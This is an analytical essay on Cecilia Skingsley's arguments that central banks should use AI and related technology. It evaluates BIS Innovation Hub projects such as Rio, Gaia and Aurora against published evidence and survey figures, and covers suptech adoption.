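# Cecilia Skingsley's case for central banks to adopt AI in supervision and operations

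## Why Skingsley says central banks cannot only watch

Central banks issue a country's money, set its interest rates and run the systems through which banks pay one another. Many also supervise the banks. Cecilia Skingsley, a Swedish economist, argued that they cannot do this work in a financial system changed by technology unless they learn to use the technology themselves. She was then head of the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where central banks build and test new tools together. She included artificial intelligence (AI) among these technologies, but spoke of it briefly and usually in a list with others.

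Skingsley came to the subject from markets and journalism. She told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in April 2023 that she had handled the Swedish government's communications on the country's banking crisis of the early 1990s, worked for years as a journalist and researched bond and currency markets. In May 2013, when she was chief economist of the Swedish bank Swedbank, Sveriges Riksbank's *Nya vice riksbankschefer* (2013) announced her appointment as deputy governor of Sweden's central bank. At the Riksbank she proposed a digital krona, as Swedes were giving up cash. The BIS (2022) then appointed her Head of the Hub for five years from 14 September 2022. She stayed for less than three years because the Swedish government made her County Governor of Stockholm from 15 June 2025. In *Statement on the appointment of Cecilia Skingsley as County Governor of Stockholm* (2025), Agustín Carstens,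 then general manager of the BIS, credited the Hub under her leadership with more than 30 finished projects. The BIS (2025) chose Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli of the International Monetary Fund to succeed her from 1 March 2026.

The BIS dates from 1930 and acts as a bank for central banks (Hong Kong Government, 2019). Sixty-three central banks and monetary authorities now belong to it, according to BIS's *Overview*, and the Hub is one of its four main departments. The BIS (2019) asked the Hub to study technology trends that affect central banking, connect central banks' own experts on innovation, and develop "public goods", meaning tools and findings open to all central banks and not sold for profit. The Hub has seven centres, from Toronto to Singapore, which it runs jointly with the central banks that host them. They build prototypes and proofs of concept (small builds that show an idea can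 work but are not ready for daily use), and the BIS describes all the projects as experimental. Whenever Skingsley explained the Hub, she said that it shows what is possible and leaves each country's authorities to decide what should be done. She had no power to make a central bank adopt anything, so she had to rely on persuasion.

### The argument from action and competence

Skingsley (2024) made that case most fully in *Change happens*, a speech of about ten minutes at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia on 23 October 2024. She spoke for herself, not for the BIS, and asked why central banks should care about innovation at all.

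She began with monetary analysis. To set interest rates, a central bank has to understand credit, output, prices and jobs, and new technology can change how all of these behave. She had similarly said in a podcast published by the BIS (2023) that central banks must follow structural changes in the economy as well as the business cycle. She also pointed to oversight, because an authority that checks whether banks and market infrastructure are safe needs to know what technology they use and what would happen if it changed or failed. In a 2024 statement carried by Markets Media, she said more generally that as the industry adopts new technologies, central banks have to understand how these affect their core work.

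The argument so far requires central banks only to understand the technology, which they could do by watching. Skingsley's next point was meant to show that watching is not enough. She told the Philadelphia audience that central banks "do not just think" but also act, which gives them "skin in the technology game". They trade in markets to bring interest rates to the level they have chosen, operate payment systems that move very large sums every day, and supply banknotes. Because they run part of the system they oversee, they have to decide whether to change their own systems when the technology of finance changes.

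She also said that trust in money rests on the central bank's policy framework, its independence and its competence to carry out its role. That competence, she said, "increasingly means the ability to use technology better".

Skingsley's case for acting only loosely supports adopting AI, because a central bank could fully accept that it has a stake in technology and still conclude that it should move late. She conceded that running critical systems adds caution, since these systems need the highest resilience against cyber attacks and breakdowns. In one of her historical examples, American stockbrokers raced to use computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and the firms that ran them well bought out the ones that did not. But no competitor will buy out a central bank that falls behind. The penalty would have to be a loss of trust after some visible failure, and she offered no evidence on how much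 public trust depends on a central bank's technical skill.

Skingsley had stressed in London the year before that trust cannot come from technology itself, and had cited Carstens's view that institutions and social conventions sustain money. The two positions are compatible if technology is only a means. A central bank then keeps its trust by doing its job well, whether with new tools or old ones. The case for new tools therefore depends on showing that the old ones no longer work, which Skingsley tries to do with her best example.

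### "Nobody to call"

In *Walk the Talk*, a speech to the Bank of England's research conference on 28 February 2023, Skingsley (2023) said that central banks used to follow markets by telephoning market makers, the dealers who quote prices to both buyers and sellers. They asked how prices were moving and how liquid the market was, meaning how much one could trade without shifting the price. On the podcast, she recalled from her own time in trading rooms in the 1990s that a few calls gave "a rough picture". In the speech, she said that transactions now take milliseconds, and that "there is nobody to call" when machines trade with each other.

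The change Skingsley describes began before her speech. Over 70% of spot currency trading (trading for immediate delivery) had been electronic since 2013, according to survey data in the BIS Markets Committee's *Monitoring of fast-paced electronic markets* (2018). On EBS, one of the main platforms where dealers trade currencies with each other, algorithms submitted an estimated 70% of orders. The committee, a forum of central bank officials responsible for market operations, made a point close to Skingsley's when it warned that voice dealers may see less of the flows that move prices in the short term.

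Yet the committee's study group drew on structured interviews with market participants for the same report. People still design the algorithms, set their limits and answer for their losses, and a central bank can call them. But they can no longer give a reliable account of what the market is doing at that minute. Skingsley's softer wording on the podcast, that there are "not many to call anymore", is more accurate.

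Her remedy was Project Rio, a live monitor of the currency market that the Hub's Swiss Centre built with the Swiss National Bank. According to Finextra's report on Carstens's early plans, the BIS had consulted 40 central banks and wanted a tool that could handle seven million market updates an hour. A small team then worked on it for two and a half years. The technical details are in the BIS white paper *Project Rio* (2025), published after Skingsley had left.

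Rio takes in live orders and trades from EBS and its rival LSEG FX Matching, formerly Reuters Matching. Each platform keeps a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell a currency pair at stated prices. The platforms send out only the changes to this list, so Rio has to clean the messages and rebuild the full book before other programs can calculate measures from it. One measure is the bid-offer spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. If the best bid for a euro is 1.1000 dollars and the best offer is 1.1001, the spread is about 0.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A widening spread is a sign of thinning liquidity. Rio also computes the volume on offer at each price, the number of trades, the balance of buys over sells, and volatility. Because a spread that is normal late at night may be alarming at noon, Rio allows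 for the time of day when it compares the main measures with their distribution over the previous four weeks. This lets an analyst tell a quiet market from a broken one.

Skingsley's account of the tool's speed needs correcting. She told the London audience that it computed its measures "in milliseconds" and that the Hub aimed to monitor at the pace of trading. The BIS itself reports a delay that is often below two seconds, and some of the more complex measures update only once a minute. In February 2017, EBS had begun sending price updates to selected clients every 5 milliseconds. A two-second delay is short enough for a person watching a screen, but it is 400 times as long as the interval between those updates.

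Rio also misses some trades that central banks could learn about by telephone. Large banks now match many client trades internally, where no outside platform records them, and the main platforms' share of trading has shrunk. The BIS responds that prices still form on these platforms and that trading returns to them when markets are under stress, which is when a central bank most needs to monitor them. However, order books are anonymous. They can show that liquidity has vanished but not who withdrew it or why, so someone still has to find that out by telephone.

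Nine central banks tried Rio for several months and gave it an average satisfaction rating of 82%. Users called it intuitive and said it fitted into their existing routines. This is decent evidence that the tool was pleasant and useful, but weaker evidence that it improved monitoring, because the BIS reported no comparison of whether people with Rio noticed trouble sooner than people without it. The Hub has since worked with the Central Bank of Brazil to extend Rio to futures on the Brazilian real. Rio also prompted further work at the Swiss National Bank on live data that now supports the bank's most critical operations. But the white paper names no central bank that adopted Rio itself as a permanent system. The BIS web page for *Project Rio*, last updated on 17 November 2025, still listed the project as "Ongoing".

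### Whether understanding requires use

Rio is good evidence that a central bank needs fast tools to follow fast markets, but Skingsley's claim was broader. She said on the podcast that one has to understand the technology as well as follow the economy, and that "in order to do it fully, you have to experiment." She ended the Philadelphia speech with nearly the same thought. She did not say in either place why reading, asking and inspecting would fall short, or name a central bank that misjudged a technology because it had studied it only from outside.

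An authority could also learn by hiring people who have built trading algorithms or AI models in industry. It could require firms to disclose how their systems work and what tests they have run, as supervisors already do in many other areas. Or it could buy a finished product. The history of Rio offers mixed evidence on these options.

Hiring outsiders was part of the experiment, not a substitute for it. Two economists and a software architect started the project with two engineers from an external firm, and the architect later led a team of outside engineers, consultants and designers. The outsiders knew the software but could not know which measures a central bank watches or what counts as unusual. The team learned this by showing prototypes to seven central banks and revising them in response. Such requirements are hard to write down in advance, which is a better argument for experimenting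 than any Skingsley gave in her speeches.

Buying a system was difficult because commercial systems mostly served trading firms and suited central banks poorly. Senior managers the Hub interviewed during the pilot still liked the idea of a subscription service they could open in a browser. They wanted the picture of the market and apparently did not mind missing what they would have learned by building the tool.

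The inference looks weakest for disclosure. Building Rio, a data-streaming system, taught central bankers a good deal about data streaming but much less about the trading algorithms on the other side of the order book, because Rio records only what those algorithms do. To learn how an algorithm makes decisions, a supervisor needs its documentation, its test results and access to the people responsible for it. Experience with similar technology should help the supervisor judge a firm's answers and notice which questions it has avoided. Using the technology is therefore a valuable aid to oversight, but not a condition of it.

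Experimenting with a technology also takes less commitment than adopting it. Skingsley told the Philadelphia audience that the Hub's projects are "just" a first look and do not commit anyone, and she advised institutions to keep experiments separate from daily operations. If a shared trial in Basel or Singapore can provide the understanding, a central bank can send two people and leave its own systems unchanged. The argument from understanding therefore supports the Hub more directly than it supports the use of new technology in each central bank. To support that use, Skingsley needs the argument from competence, which has to hold for each task, as it does for monitoring fast currency markets.

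### How much of this is about AI

Most of Skingsley's argument does not depend on AI. She mentions AI once in the London speech, in a list with machine learning, decentralised finance and cyber vulnerability. In Philadelphia she named AI and tokenisation (the recording of money and other assets as digital tokens on programmable platforms) as fields in which the Hub had several projects, then called AI "an obvious example" of innovation that affects the economy. Rio, her most concrete case, uses data streaming and standard statistics. When the BIS announced her appointment in 2022, it listed six priority themes for the Hub, including digital currencies and green finance but not AI, which the Hub's current programme puts first.

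Some months after Skingsley left, the BIS made the same argument directly about AI. In a report covered in ABA Banking Journal's *BIS urges central banks to reconsider approach to AI* (2025), it said central banks and other authorities need to "raise their game" both as observers of AI's effects and as users of it, the two roles Skingsley had paired.

There is a little evidence on whether using AI helps central banks understand it. NDTV reported that the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank for central banks and public investors, surveyed ten central banks and found that those furthest along in adopting AI were the most cautious about its risks. Skingsley could fairly cite this as support, since people who have used a technology are likely to know where it fails. But a survey of ten institutions is only suggestive, and the cautious banks may have been cautious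 before they adopted AI.

Moving from experiment to reliance is also harder with AI than it was with Rio. An analyst who doubts a bid-offer spread can look up the two prices and subtract, but to check a language model's summary of a bank's risk reports, someone has to read the reports.

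## AI and other technology in bank supervision

Bank supervisors check that each bank is sound and follows the rules. They collect figures from banks, read many reports and other documents, judge banks' risks, and decide who may open a bank or sit on its board. Authorities call the digital tools for this work suptech, short for supervisory technology, whether or not the tools use AI. In *Sharper supervision in an era of technology races*, a speech in London on 15 April 2024, Skingsley (2024) called suptech critical to effective supervision and asked private firms to help build it. She also admitted that the field had seen "a lot of experimentation but little deployment".

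### Which tools use AI

Skingsley gave three examples of suptech: dashboards that track a bank's capital, liquidity and risks; programs that analyse social media, news and financial statements; and tools that automate tasks such as licensing. Of these, only the text analysis clearly depends on AI. A dashboard displays ratios that people have defined, and a licensing tool may only send forms to the right staff.

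Collecting reports is mostly plain automation too. Banks upload files to a portal, and a program checks them for errors. Prenio (2024) interviewed eight supervisory authorities for *Peering through the hype* and found that some risk assessment tools use AI and others don't. One authority had a tool that charts new mortgages by features such as interest rate and loan size relative to the home's value, so that supervisors can compare banks. Another used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, to find loans that small lenders had put in the wrong risk class. The program covers a lender's entire loan book in less time than staff need to check a sample. Because the authority oversees so many small lenders, the unit responsible for them now depends on the program.

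The results were more mixed for tools that read documents. One authority's main information system includes a language program that screens questionnaires from would-be bank directors and highlights possible problems. But supervisors did not widely adopt a tool for analysing board minutes. Its developers had only two and a half years of minutes from a few institutions, in differing formats, and supervisors had to ask a separate data unit to run it. Social media monitoring, one of Skingsley's own examples, also had problems. Some platforms stopped letting outsiders copy posts automatically. Supervisors had also never relied on such material, so the tool added a task instead of shortening an existing one.

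### The survey behind the speech

Skingsley told her London audience that suptech tools were already in use in over 90% of the 50 jurisdictions studied. She attributed the research to the Hub and the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works on regulation and supervision. In *The transformative power of innovation in the financial system* (2024), a speech in Mauritius that September, she attributed it to the Hub's London Centre alone and applied the 90% figure to institutions rather than jurisdictions.

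The BIS published the underlying report, *Building a more diverse suptech ecosystem* (Prenio, Pustelnikov and Yeo, 2024), on 27 May 2024, six weeks after the London speech. Fifty national authorities in 45 jurisdictions answered the survey in the summer of 2023. Prenio later reported that 47 of them had some suptech initiative and 44, or 88% of all respondents, had deployed at least one tool. The share exceeds 90% only if the three authorities without an initiative are excluded.

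Skingsley also said that 80% of the institutions had a "dedicated internal resource" to build tools. In the report, 82% build tools internally, but many authorities spread the work over several departments, and Prenio and colleagues could not tell from the answers whether anyone had time set aside for it.

These slips matter less than the headline figure's low bar, under which an authority with a single dashboard counts as having deployed suptech. Skingsley herself said that most tools were immature, that they largely digitised existing work, and that those built in-house often stayed at the prototype stage. A second survey by Prenio, of 32 authorities in February and March 2024, used stricter measures. It found that 72% had at least one tool they considered successfully deployed, and 53% had one that had become critical, meaning supervisors could not do some part of their work without it.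 The respondents came from a network of the authorities most active in suptech, so the shares among all supervisors are probably lower.

Most authorities that assessed their tools judged success by how much staff used them. Few counted the supervisory problems a tool had found. The surveys therefore provide fair evidence that suptech saves effort, but little evidence about whether it helps supervisors identify a failing bank.

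### Whether better purchasing would help

Skingsley blamed part of the problem on the market for suptech. About half of the vendors in a London Centre survey said they could not see what authorities needed most, about half found the market small, and over two thirds complained of long or complex procurement. She worried that slow purchasing would drive away small firms, where she thought new ideas often appear first.

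The BIS ran the survey with the consulting firm EY and the RegTech Association. Only 25 firms took part, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, so "half" means 13 firms and "over two thirds" means 17. The results describe the small vendors Skingsley was worried about, but leave out the large technology companies that authorities also buy from.

Skingsley proposed more events where vendors can show their products, and more hackathons, where teams build prototypes in a few days. She also wanted authorities to state their needs more clearly and make purchasing easier for firms of all sizes. By her figures, 64% of the vendors already engaged with authorities by showcasing products and 44% through hackathons, yet half still could not see what authorities wanted. Vendors may learn little about an authority's problems by showing it their products. They can learn more at a hackathon if supervisors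 choose the problems. The most direct remedy, which Prenio and colleagues recommended, is for authorities to tell the market their suptech strategy and needs.

Skingsley accepted that the law requires public bodies to buy fairly and openly, and she proposed no specific change to procurement. She also did not mention the lack of cooperation between teams within authorities, which 52% of the vendors named as an obstacle.

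Easier purchasing would not remove many of the causes of failure. The tools that Prenio saw fail lacked a usable interface, good data, computing power or the confidence of supervisors. *Making suptech work* partly supports Skingsley, because Gambacorta and colleagues (2025) found that reliance on in-house development is associated with early-stage AI experiments. But a dedicated suptech unit, which an authority has to create for itself, mattered most for the number of tools deployed.

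Buying also has risks that Skingsley did not discuss. Chiu and Prenio (2026), in *High expectation but low integration*, warn that vendors build their own models into their products, which makes it hard for an authority to leave, and that many authorities seem to be choosing the same vendor. The Central Bank of Brazil avoided these risks by building its own supervision platform from 2015, one module at a time, and its supervisors now find all their data and documents there. In-house tools can get past the prototype stage if an authority keeps investing in them.

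### Ellipse: live news and old data

The Hub responded to immature suptech by building prototypes that any authority could use. One of them, Ellipse, was complete before Skingsley arrived. The Hub's Singapore Centre and the Monetary Authority of Singapore started it in 2021 because, according to BIS's *Project Ellipse* (2022), supervisors had to judge fast-changing risks from standard forms that banks filled in infrequently.

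The BIS web page *Ellipse* describes the project's two phases. The first explored reporting rules written as computer code, with a common data model, meaning one set of definitions that authorities in different countries could share. Banks' systems could then produce detailed data in the same form everywhere. In the second phase, the team combined text about current events with banks' existing reports on their large exposures, which are their biggest claims on single borrowers or groups of connected borrowers. The team used machine learning and language analysis to identify linked risks and measure whether the text was positive or negative, and network analysis to map who was exposed to whom. If news about a large property company turned bad, for example, a supervisor could receive an alert and see which banks had lent to it.

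Ellipse uses live news, but its second phase took banks' exposures from existing regulatory reports, so its map of those exposures was only as current as each bank's last filing. To fix that, authorities and banks would have to adopt the kind of reporting explored in the first phase, which means changing rules and systems in many countries. Better AI would not remove the need for those changes. The BIS page also gives no figures on how many alerts identified real problems, so it is hard to judge whether Ellipse would help supervisors or flood them with false alarms.

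Finextra quoted Ross Leckow, then acting head of the Hub, as saying that the prototype could be "a game-changer". A year later, Skingsley described it more modestly on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast as "basically a database" from which supervisors could build their own dashboards. The BIS now lists the project as concluded on its *Project Ellipse* page.

Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues (2025) report in *Gen AI in action* that the Ellipse code is still available to a community of 19 institutions. In June 2024 more than 50 people from 15 institutions met for three and a half days to build tools with large language models, which learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. A team from the Philippine central bank built an assistant that answers supervisors' questions and checks bank documents against the rules. Members share all such code, which helps authorities that could not develop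 it alone. But Hoffmann and colleagues name no authority that uses Ellipse in daily supervision.

### Gaia: finding numbers in company reports

Gaia is a better test of AI because the Hub measured its errors. The Hub's Eurosystem Centre worked with the Bank of Spain, Germany's Bundesbank and the European Central Bank (ECB) to extract climate data from company reports, where the figures may appear in a table, a footnote or a picture. BIS's technical report, *Project Gaia* (2024), describes how the team looked for 20 indicators, such as greenhouse gas emissions and energy use, in 2,328 public documents covering 2018 to 2022 from 187 financial institutions.

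Gaia splits the reports into pages and converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its text. A language model writes a short definition of the indicator, based on reporting standards, and Gaia converts that into an embedding too. It picks the five pages whose embeddings are closest to the definition's. This works even if a company uses an unusual name for the indicator or writes in Spanish. Gaia sends the five pages to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with a prompt for the value, its unit, the page number, a short quotation and a certainty score. If the pages do not contain the figure, GPT-4 has to leave the value blank.

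The team checked 163 randomly chosen results by hand. Gaia had produced a number in 104 of them, of which 83 were right, 19 (nearly one in five) were wrong and 2 could not be settled. It had left the other 59 blank, and the checker agreed in 58 of those cases that the report did not contain the figure. The team also compared Gaia's figures for companies' direct emissions with three commercial databases, and 74% came within 2% of at least one of them. This is a lenient test, because the databases often disagreed with each other.

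Some of the errors came from complicated tables, and others from companies that defined an indicator in their own way. When a company had no figure for a given year, Gaia also sometimes returned the one from the most recent year available. This third kind of error is more troubling for anyone studying trends, because it would make emissions look flat in years when the company hadn't reported them.

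An earlier version had performed much worse. It repeatedly gave emissions of exactly 1,500,000 tonnes and cited company reports that did not exist, with invented quotations. The team largely stopped this by switching to GPT-4, instructing the model to use only the pages supplied, and turning off the randomness in its answers. Overconfidence was harder to remove. The model once answered with 100% certainty that a company had no partnerships with environmental organisations, when the selected pages simply didn't mention any.

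Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and Gaia lets users replace the model, so these error rates are a poor guide to what it could do in late 2026. With any model, the page number and quotation would let an analyst check a figure in moments without rereading the report, which removes much of the difficulty with relying on AI for this task. They do not help when the model returns a blank or answers a broad question about a company, because the analyst cannot tell what the model missed.

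When Gaia came out as a proof of concept, Skingsley called it "a powerful tool for climate risk analysis" in a statement carried by the Bank of Spain's *Project Gaia enables climate risk analysis using artificial intelligence*. The BIS's *Project Gaia* web page, last updated on 19 March 2024, lists the project as ongoing. Prenio criticised international suptech experiments for concentrating on topics such as climate risk and cryptoassets without considering enough how national supervisors work. The criticism applies only partly to Gaia, whose designers surveyed 45 specialists and made figures traceable because users asked for it. But Gaia does help supervisors with only one new topic, unlike the machine-learning tool for misclassified loans, which took over a job they already had to do.

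### From trials to daily use

Suptech of some kind is now common. CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, counted 171 authorities in 107 countries with live tools. Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026) reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, surveyed 49 of its members in early 2025 and concluded that suptech "is no longer experimental". Both findings cover tools with and without AI, and CCAF's count has the same weakness as Skingsley's 90%.

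Use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, is much lower. For *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using it for supervision, but only 12 had put it into use. Only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process, and at the others using the tools was optional.

Supervisors mostly used AI tools to draft and edit inspection reports or to summarise and translate documents, often with public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Authorities were also developing chatbots to answer questions about regulations and cite the relevant text. In more ambitious projects, they tried to use AI to assess banks' recovery plans, or to measure from board minutes how far one director dominated the discussion. Outdated computer systems, data security and a lack of technical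 skills held authorities back, and supervisors were reluctant to trust tools that gave inaccurate answers. S&P Global cites a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors in which 54% reported that they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models.

The newest survey suggests that the use of generative AI in supervision is growing slowly. Chiu and Prenio surveyed 43 authorities between February and April 2026. Generative AI was used in supervision by almost half of the 23 authorities that had at least partly integrated their systems for collecting data, analysing it and managing work, and by 20% of the rest. That is about 15 authorities in total, or roughly a third, up from 12 of 42 a year earlier. The respondents were not identical in the two years, so the true change could be somewhat larger or smaller. Older forms of AI were more common. More than half of the first group used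 them, as did 40% of the rest.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority modernised its supervision before adding much AI. Its Supervision360 platform keeps each bank's documents, correspondence and risk data in one place and handles more than 1,000 supervisory activities a year. Over 90% of the intended users work in it several times a week. The authority is only now adding generative AI, partly to help supervisors draw on written material when they rate banks. The ECB is further along. Its main supervision system already supports over 70% of its supervisory processes, and in February 2026 the ECB launched a first version of a single entry point meant to bring that system together with dashboards and AI assistants.

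One authority, which Chiu and Prenio do not name, has gone further by using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The agent checks whether a regulatory application is complete, looks up data on the firm and checks the application against other requirements. It can then return the application for revision, pass it to a supervisor or approve it. Such an agent needs access to connected systems, and only eight of the 43 authorities had fully connected theirs. Chiu and Prenio give no figures on how many applications the agent approves or how often it is wrong.

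## AI in economic analysis, payments and daily operations

Skingsley makes her case for AI outside supervision mainly in two short texts. In the BIS press release *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (25 June 2024), she said that central banks "were early adopters of machine learning" and are therefore well placed to use AI's ability to find structure in unstructured data, such as text and images. In a passage of her Mauritius speech that September, she called data "the key ingredient" of recent AI and said that central banks could use the new models to compile statistics, analyse the economy, supervise banks, oversee payment systems and look for financial risks.

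Skingsley took most of this economic argument from BIS economists and added the Hub's projects as examples. She told the Mauritius audience that she was drawing on *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), the AI chapter of the latest BIS annual report, and her remark about early adopters closely follows a sentence in it. The chapter also paired the roles of observer and user of AI, four months before her Philadelphia speech.

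### The economists' argument

The economists found AI particularly promising for nowcasting, which means estimating the present state of the economy before official statistics appear. They saw two obstacles to it, the scarcity of timely data and the need to build a separate model for each task. A language model could help with the data shortage by turning news reports and company statements into an index of how optimistic firms are. It could also reduce the need for separate models, because a program that has learned to predict the next word in a text can also predict the next number in a series, often without new training.

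The chapter gives examples from earlier research. One team measured supply chain bottlenecks by using AI to read the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's summary of what businesses in its 12 districts report. Another used a neural network, a program that learns complicated relationships from examples, to divide inflation into the parts that come from past inflation, expectations, spare capacity and international prices.

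The economists expected less from AI used alone to predict financial crises, because crises are rare and differ from each other, which leaves a program few examples to learn from. They also reported that language models failed a logic puzzle when its names and dates were changed. Newer models reason far better, but they still have few past crises to learn from. The other risks in the chapter, which Skingsley repeated in Mauritius, include cyber attacks and dependence on a few suppliers.

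Skingsley's inference that early adoption gives central banks an advantage today is weak, because experience with machine learning gives them staff who know the methods but doesn't give them data. Shin (2024), then the BIS's head of research, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* against "magical thinking" about AI tools and noted that private firms hold much of the unstructured data. Central banks do have access to rich payment records, but these are already structured, with a sender, a recipient, an amount and a time. Of the two projects Skingsley named in Mauritius, Gaia takes figures from text, while Aurora works on payments.

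### Aurora: catching simulated criminals

Money launderers move funds through many accounts, often across several banks and countries, and each bank sees only its own customers' part of the chain. Many banks look for suspicious payments with fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits, and an estimated 90–95% of the resulting alerts are false. The Hub's Nordic Centre tested whether machine learning and shared data would do better, and BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) reports the results.

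Real payment data is sensitive and hard to obtain, so the team made its own. It first mapped who would plausibly pay whom, using statistical patterns from real payments, and then simulated two months of transactions. The data covered 155,250 people and businesses, 29 financial institutions and six countries. The team then added simulated examples of two crimes, layering and smurfing. In layering, money fans out from one account through several layers of other accounts and comes back together at the end, with helpers keeping a little at each step. In smurfing, criminals split cash into deposits small enough to avoid reporting rules.

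The team compared a set of fixed rules with four machine-learning models:

| Model | How it looks for launderers |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Estimates a probability from a simple weighted sum of an account's features |
| Neural network | Learns more complicated relationships between the features |
| Graph neural network | Also learns from the pattern of links between accounts |
| Isolation forest | Looks for unusual accounts, without examples of known crimes |

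Each method worked separately with the records of a single bank, one country and all six countries. The rules caught at most 25% of the launderers with single-bank data. According to Shin's speech, the graph neural network caught 58% with single-bank data, 66% with national data and 79% with data from all six countries. Compared with the rules at single banks, the network produced about 40% fewer false alarms with single-bank data, and the better models produced about 75% fewer with national data.

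Replacing rules with a better model more than doubled detection before anyone shared any data. Pooling data within a country then added 8 percentage points, and pooling across borders added another 13. Sharing did more to reduce false alarms, each of which staff have to investigate. If a bank's rules raise 95 false alarms for every 5 correct ones, cutting false alarms by 75% leaves about 24.

Pooling would also expose the payments of millions of innocent people, so the team repeated the test with privacy protection. It first tried encrypting everything with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, but the encrypted files were too large to handle. The team then encrypted only the details that identify people and added random noise to the transaction data. With this protection, a central pool for all six countries caught about 75% of launderers and raised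 80% fewer false alarms than rules applied at single banks. Separate national pools caught about 60%, rising to 70% when countries kept their payment data at home and shared only what their models had learned. That arrangement is only slightly less accurate than a central pool and looks easier to agree on.

Shin presented the 79% as the result of "privacy-preserving cooperation", but in the Hub's report that level of detection comes from the test without privacy protection. The correct figure for protected data is the Hub's slightly lower one of about 75%.

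In Mauritius, Skingsley said that Aurora had demonstrated that these methods "can substantially improve detection". She did not mention that both the payments and the criminals were simulated. The team knew who every launderer was because it had created them, whereas a real bank knows only the cases that someone has caught, and a model that learns from those may mostly find similar cases. The team also assumed that every record was complete and in the same format, that each scheme ended within 14 days, and that criminals' habits stayed the same, although real criminals change their methods when banks start to notice them. The BIS itself concluded that only large trials with real data, running alongside existing systems, could show how well the approach works.

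A later BIS project, *Project Hertha* (June 2025), gives a less optimistic estimate, though it also used simulated data. The Hub's London Centre and the Bank of England simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts and ten types of laundering, to test whether the operator of a payment system could help banks by warning them about suspicious accounts. The operator alone found 39% of the illicit accounts, and banks alone found 44%. With the operator's warnings, banks found 12% more than they did alone, or roughly 49% of the total. The improvement was 26% for types of crime that were not in the models' training data.

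Hertha's 12% gain and Aurora's headline claim of finding up to three times as many launderers have different baselines. Aurora's claim compares the best model using cross-border data with simple rules at single banks, while Hertha's benchmark was banks that already ran detection models on their own customers. The closest comparison within Aurora is between the graph neural network's results with single-bank data and with national data, where the gain was 14%. The two projects therefore found fairly similar gains from sharing data within a country.

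Hertha also fits Skingsley's argument that central banks act as well as observe, because some operate instant payment systems and could send such warnings themselves. Banks would need to tell them which warnings were right, since models that learned from confirmed cases did far better than models that did not. The BIS's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, lists real-world trials as an aim of the project's second phase.

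Skingsley's other example in June 2024 was Project Raven, which uses AI to help institutions withstand cyber attacks. Neither she nor the economists' chapter gave any results for it. The economists did cite a January 2024 survey of central bank cyber experts, most of whom expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks. The survey measured expectations, so it isn't evidence that Raven or any other tool has stopped an attack.

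### Earlier figures for monetary policy

Central banks have reason to want better forecasts. Marc Jones of Reuters noted in *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* that the Federal Reserve, the ECB and others underestimated how strong inflation would be after the pandemic. In a 2024 interview with Central Banking, *Cecilia Skingsley on monetary policy tech and a unified ledger*, Skingsley said the Hub had taken up monetary policy tech because central banks asked it to explore AI tools, "mainly for forecasting".

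The first project under this heading was Neo, which the Hub's Swiss Centre runs with the Swiss National Bank. According to BIS's *Project Neo*, the team uses detailed, frequent data from Swiss companies to estimate output, consumption and inflation. Official figures on health spending, for example, are annual and arrive more than two and a half years late, while insurers' records can show changes much sooner. Flight data can show where tourists are coming from each week.

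Neo is mainly a test of new data. It uses machine learning, including familiar methods such as linear regression, but no language models, because its data is already organized. Its clearest published result is an index of import prices, which Arulraj-Cordonier, Nanut Petric and Strasser (2026) describe in *Project Neo*, a set of slides from a February 2025 workshop. The index appears weekly and up to five weeks before the official one. It also leads the consumer prices of imported goods by about two months, with a correlation of 0.8.

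The presenters called the index a noisy signal. The official index follows the prices of carefully chosen items that stay the same over time, while Neo's uses the prices paid for all imports. If importers switch to more expensive phones, Neo's index could rise even though no phone has gone up in price. The correlation also does not show how much the index would improve a forecast that already accounts for exchange rates and oil prices. The team set out to measure how much its data improves predictions, but the slides include no figure for this.

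Two projects from 2026 are better tests of the claim about unstructured data. In BIS's *Project Spectrum* (2026), the Hub, the Bundesbank and the ECB worked with a database of daily prices for 34 million products. Shops describe their goods in their own words, so someone has to assign each product to a statistical category before economists can use the prices. No staff could do this by hand. Spectrum turns each description into an embedding, as Gaia did with pages of company reports, and a machine-learning program then assigns the product to a category. This work is necessary and older methods did it badly, but sorting the products is only the first step towards a better inflation forecast.

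The Swiss National Bank applies language models to news. Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2026), in *NEOS*, present an indicator of how newspapers portray the Swiss economic outlook and show that it moved when the United States announced tariffs. According to SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, the method covers 27 million articles. A large language model writes artificial training examples, and a smaller program trained on them classifies the real articles on the bank's own computers. This lets the bank respect publishers' restrictions on the use of their texts and requires little computing power.

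Both projects support Skingsley's view that AI lets central banks use material they could not otherwise process. But the central banks got this material from outside sources, the prices from shops and the articles from newspapers.

### "We like to hold humans accountable"

Skingsley's one firm limit was that AI models should not set interest rates. Jones reported on 25 June 2024 that Skingsley objected because the models are untested and can "hallucinate", meaning they present invented facts as true. "We like to hold humans accountable," Skingsley said, adding that she could not "really see a future" in which an AI sets rates.

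Of her two reasons, accountability will hold up longer than the risk of errors. Models have become more reliable since 2024, and a central bank can measure how often they go wrong. If errors were the only objection, a good enough model would answer it. But accountability does not depend on accuracy. A rate rise costs borrowers money and can put people out of work. The officials who vote for it have to explain themselves in public and can lose their posts, a penalty that cannot apply to a model.

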